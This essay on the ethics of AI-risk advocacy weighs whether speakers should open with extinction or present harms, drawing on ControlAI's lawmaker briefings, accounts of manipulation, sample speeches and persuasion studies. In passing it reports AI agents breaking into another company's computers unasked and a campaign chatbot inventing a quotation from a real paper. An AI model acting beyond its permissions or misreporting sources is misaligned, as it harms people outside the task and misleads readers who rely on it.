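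Concern about one kind of harm can lead to a much broader law. In Britain, the death of Molly Russell, who had seen harmful content on Instagram, helped make online child safety a political issue. The Online Safety Act that followed covers far more than that kind of content, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots. The founder hopes that public anger about chatbots and children could likewise lead to testing, incident reporting and independent oversight, which would also help prevent extinction.

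The founder admits this is the least proven part of the argument. Public pressure sometimes fails, as it has with American gun control. Some tests also wouldn't serve both purposes, since a check on how a chatbot talks to teenagers might reveal nothing about whether a system could escape its developers' control.

None of this requires deception. The founder expects that a parent who first worries about AI companions may come to understand why companies can't make any of these systems reliably safe. But the post doesn't say when the parent should hear about extinction, and how honest the approach is depends largely on that.

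One reader replied that they would never join a movement focused only on extinction, because they thought the arguments were wrong and that such a movement would help AI companies advertise. They would join one that cared about harms already visible. A speech that mentions only extinction would lose this person, even though they might support a law on testing. But if they joined a campaign about visible harms and then found that its leaders cared mainly about extinction, they might well feel used.

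One solution is to be open about the disagreement. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, PauseAI US welcomes people with any worry about AI, as long as they agree with its proposed solutions. Members can work together even if their reasons differ.

### The case for naming the main fear

Nate Soares argues for bluntness in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He thinks that a speaker who seems ashamed of believing AI could kill everyone invites listeners to treat the belief as shameful. He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he had urged the other guests to speak their minds. The most serious danger they raised was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger fear, that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would wipe out humanity, and that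 this could start in as little as three years.

Soares also thinks people notice when a proposal doesn't match the fear behind it. His example is SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risk that the governor vetoed in 2024. He had advised making the bill much more explicit about extinction and giving it stronger rules, but by his account it did little more than require annual safety reports. Politicians treated it as ordinary regulation of a promising industry. This doesn't surprise Soares, because he thinks people who expected everyone to die would ask for more than an annual report. A friend of his who helped draft the bill concluded instead that a slightly weaker version might have passed. Soares concedes that the evidence didn't favour either view.

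His other evidence is the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder. The book doesn't soften its message. The two asked about seven national security professionals to endorse it, and five praised it strongly, but most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment. Those who praised it had a whole book of argument to consider, so their reaction is weak evidence about how a newcomer would react to a first sentence.

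Soares's own standard allows a speaker to open with something other than extinction. He asks whether she has "straightforwardly named the key issue", which she could do a minute into a talk. He would also let her tell a senator that they can work together where their interests overlap, even if they disagree about the danger. He objects when someone who thinks superintelligence is the pressing danger says only that it would be bad if terrorists used AI to make bioweapons. The same statement would be honest from someone who mainly feared bioweapons.

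A speaker can name a fear plainly without treating it as obvious. One commenter warned Soares that if a speaker presents a contentious claim as self-evident, listeners may wonder whether she thinks they are idiots. Another noticed that his good examples state what the speaker believes, which leaves the listener free to disagree. The bad ones include phrases such as "we can all agree", which pressure the listener to go along.

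### ControlAI's briefings

The founder cites ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, as a counterexample to their own view. Its staff talk to politicians directly about extinction, and more than a hundred politicians have supported its campaign. The founder accepts that this works on legislators but doubts it can mobilise the public.

García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes meetings she held for ControlAI with members of the UK's legislatures between late 2024 and May 2025. Between 80 and 85 percent of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, usually from occasional use of a chatbot. People had told ControlAI that no lawmaker would support its strongly worded statement, but one in three of those she met did.

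She opens with the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, hands over the list of signatories and explains who the leading scientists are. Then she turns to what worries them and how companies develop AI. If she opened with "AI poses an extinction risk", she expects people would ask "How so?", and she would have to prove it as an unknown campaigner. Her first sentence still mentions extinction, but as a concern of people with more authority than she has.

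She also quotes Yudkowsky's advice to argue by "starting from what the audience already knows or accepts". This is a reason to explain how AI works before describing how it might escape control, but not to hide where the explanation is going. García Martínez warns campaigners who believe in extinction risk that they are "not doing anyone any favours by concealing that fact".

The campaign has since grown. By 5 May 2026, according to lgonza, 125 UK lawmakers had signed ControlAI's statement. About 48.5 percent of those who met its staff without already supporting it went on to sign. Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 impact report*, also puts the rate at about one in two. In Canada, where a single staff member had briefed over 135 lawmakers by November 2026, more than 40 publicly supported a similar campaign, as Ishual (2026) reports in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk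 advocacy!*

In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the British prime minister to back a bill banning superintelligence. The government declined (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). American lawmakers had also proposed a ban (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*), so ControlAI's briefings in Britain were probably not the only reason politicians took up the idea.

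These results are good evidence that a speaker can mention extinction at once and still win support from newcomers. They can't show that this wins more support than starting with present harms, because ControlAI had no group of lawmakers who heard about those first. The lawmakers it met had also agreed to a meeting, and some others signed without one. If each of the roughly 160 meetings was with a different lawmaker who wasn't yet a supporter, a rate of 48.5 percent would account for about 78 of the 125 signatures.

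The statement reports that scientists and company heads consider preventing extinction a priority, then declares that superintelligence "would compromise national and global security" and calls for binding regulation. A politician could sign it while thinking extinction very unlikely. lgonza and a co-author also belong to a group that some ControlAI staff helped to found. They declare this conflict of interest.

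ControlAI could compare the two openings by choosing one at random for each briefing. With 80 lawmakers in each group, the comparison would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 22 percentage points in the share who sign, but it would be too small to show whether one opening is slightly better.

### Order, topic, omission and pretence

"Starting with present harms" can mean several things. A speaker can tell an audience about job losses first and then about extinction. She can discuss only chatbots in schools, for example, and leave extinction for another day. She can ask people to support a rule without mentioning her main reason for wanting it. Or she can act angry about a harm she considers trivial.

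Robert Noggle, one of several philosophers who have proposed accounts of manipulation, argued that a manipulator tries to give other people beliefs, desires or emotions that the manipulator considers inappropriate. On this view, a speaker can frighten an audience honestly if she thinks the danger warrants that much fear. She manipulates them if she stirs up anger about something she thinks harmless, even if every sentence is true. A standard of accuracy should therefore cover the impression she creates as well as her words.

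A small change in wording can make a claim fail this standard. According to the headline on ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, top experts say that AI poses an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war". The 2023 Statement is weaker, because it puts AI alongside nuclear war only as a priority and doesn't claim that the dangers are equally large.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. Their definition suggests that a speaker should tell listeners what she wants, and her main reason for wanting it, before she asks them for anything. But she can leave some choices unexplained, such as why she began with a joke, without manipulating anyone. Some manipulation is also open, such as making a friend feel guilty until they agree.

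A third test is whether listeners would object if they learned why the speaker had made her choice. Kant applied a similar test to politics, holding that a policy affecting other people's rights is unjust if it can't survive being made public. A speaker can easily admit "I began with jobs because you already know about them," but not "I left out extinction because you wouldn't have signed."

The last test is whether the method would work equally well for a false claim. Moti Gorin has argued that people can manipulate others even with true statements and good reasons, so accuracy alone isn't enough. Evidence that listeners can check tends to favour true claims, whereas a moving story or a likeable speaker can help a false claim as much as a true one.

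| Choice | Accurate? | Main reason disclosed? | Would listeners object? | Works as well for a false claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order: jobs, then extinction | Yes, if both claims are | Yes, if extinction comes before any request | Probably not | Partly, if it works by earning trust |
| Topic: only chatbots in schools | Yes | Not needed if the speaker asks for nothing that depends on it | Probably not | Depends on the evidence |
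| Omission: a request without the main reason | The sentences may be, but the impression may not | No | Often | Often |
| Pretence: anger about a harm she thinks trivial | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Opening with job losses might lead an audience to trust the speaker, and that trust would make her more persuasive about extinction whether or not she was right. This doesn't make the order dishonest, because a clear voice would help her in the same way. But she still has to give separate evidence for her claim about extinction. She should also present the main objections, since an audience can't judge the claim properly without them.

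Omission is the hardest case. People often support a law for different reasons, and nobody expects a campaigner to list all of hers. Suppose she asks for independent testing of AI and mentions only the benefit to children. If testing would protect children, her supporters get what she promised. Now suppose she asks for a halt to all advanced AI development, again mentioning only children. A halt might delay new medicines, and she may think that only the danger of extinction justifies that delay. This omission is much more serious because her listeners can't properly judge whether the delay is justified without hearing that reason.

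It is especially tempting to feign agreement about data centres, because local opposition to them is strong. A former climate activist who now works on AI safety told Transformer that safety advocates and other critics of AI struggle to agree about the centres' water use. An advocate who considers the water use minor can still campaign alongside people who oppose a data centre because of it, but she can't honestly tell them that she shares their alarm.

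### One opening minute, written three ways

Suppose the speaker is addressing parents in an American library. She thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI will kill everyone this century. She worries about chatbots and children too, though less, and thinks the data centre planned nearby will use too little water to matter. She wants people to sign a petition for independent safety tests. She could begin with her main fear:

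> I think there's about a one in ten chance that AI kills everyone this century, and that's why I'm here. Plenty of experts think my estimate is far too high, and you may agree with them by the time I've finished. Companies are trying to build AI that's better than people at almost everything, and nobody knows how to make sure it does what we want. This July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers without being asked to. That shows developers can lose control of their AI, though it doesn't prove AI could defeat us. Later I'll ask you to sign a petition for independent safety tests. The tests would also help protect children who use chatbots, so you might want to sign even if you think I'm wrong about extinction.

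Or she could begin with a present harm and explain why:

> Some of your children probably talk to chatbots. That worries me, because a company can release one to millions of children without any independent test of how it behaves with them. I'm starting there because it's happening now and you can see it for yourselves, but I'm more worried that AI will kill everyone this century. I think there's about a one in ten chance of that, because companies are racing to build systems they don't know how to control. Plenty of experts think that's far too high. I'll go through both problems and then ask you to sign a petition for independent safety tests. I'd want those tests even if the risk to children were the only problem, and the other danger makes me want them more.

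Or she could leave extinction out:

> Some of your children probably talk to chatbots. A company can release one to millions of children without any independent test of how it treats them. That careless treatment of our children makes me angry, and it should make you angry. I'm also angry about the data centre these companies want to build outside town, because of how much water it'll take from our river in a dry summer. I'm here tonight for our kids and our water. There's a petition by the door for independent safety tests on AI. It takes a minute to sign, and if enough of us do it, they'll have to listen.

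The first two versions meet the standards of accuracy and disclosure. The second delays stating her main fear by only about 20 seconds, and she could tell anyone why she chose that order. The second version would be dishonest if she didn't want the tests for the children's sake. The first is safer if people might leave almost immediately, but it may lose listeners like the reader who rejected a movement focused on extinction. No experiment has shown which order persuades more newcomers.

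In the third version, the speaker fakes her anger about the water and lies about why she came. The petition wouldn't save any water. If she cut the data centre and the lie, only the omission would remain. Many parents might not mind that, but they would have good reason to mind if she later told a legislator that 200 local parents had signed because they feared extinction.

### What honesty costs

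Telling people that you want to change their minds might put them on their guard. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested this in conversations about conspiracy theories. Each participant described a theory they believed and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with an AI system that argued against it, and rated it again. The first experiment, with 1,290 Americans, randomly varied the conversation:

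| Version of the conversation | People | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 333 | 10.9 |
| Participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 |
| Participants were told it was a debate | 131 | 11.9 |
| AI had instructions to inform, not persuade | 127 | 11.6 |
| AI had instructions to be brief | 137 | 13.8 |
| AI had instructions to persuade without facts or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 |

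Announcing the intention to persuade made no detectable difference, but removing the facts and reasoning eliminated about two thirds of the persuasive effect. A speaker with good evidence may therefore lose little by being open about trying to persuade. However, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points, so the announcement might have reduced the effect by as much as half, or not at all.

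The conversations also differ from a talk on AI risk because the AI answered each person's own reasons, which a speaker can't do for a whole room. In the second experiment, a single tailored message worked nearly as well, with a fall of 11.8 points compared with 14.6 for a full conversation and 1.4 for a chat about something unrelated. A more important difference is that there is plenty of evidence against popular conspiracy theories, whereas the case for extinction depends on predictions about systems that don't exist yet. Admitting an intention to persuade is also less risky than admitting a belief that many people find absurd, and the study didn't test the second kind of admission.

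Mentioning extinction may lose a speaker some supporters at first, but leaving it out can lose her more later. As an invented example, suppose 26 listeners sign her petition if she mentions extinction and 30 sign if she doesn't. If those 30 find out what she left out, ten feel deceived and refuse to help again. Omission then leaves her with more supporters for her next campaign only if the probability that they find out is below 40 percent. A campaigner who has written publicly about extinction should expect it to be higher, because anyone can look her up. Even if discovery were less likely, the omission would be no more honest.

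An argument that emphasises facts can still be inaccurate. *How do AI models persuade?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes experiments with over 76,000 people in which 19 AI models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Telling the models to emphasise facts and evidence made them 27 percent more persuasive than simply telling them to persuade, a bigger gain than storytelling or any other strategy produced. But the techniques that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

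AISI cautions that this doesn't mean false claims persuade better than true ones. As the models tried to supply more facts, they may have run out of reliable ones and used weaker material. If so, the false claims may not have made the arguments more persuasive. But listeners evidently didn't reject the arguments because of them, so a long list of factual claims can still persuade people when some are wrong.

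Someone arguing that AI could cause extinction may soon run out of solid evidence and be tempted to fill the remaining time with whatever sounds convincing. The risk of making unsupported claims is greater if she gets her material from an AI system. When campaigners released a chatbot to explain the danger, one user found that it had cited a real paper for a figure and a quotation that weren't in it. Its developer replied that the chatbot rarely discussed surveys and mostly made valid arguments. That may be true, but a newcomer who caught the invented quotation would have little reason to trust the rest.
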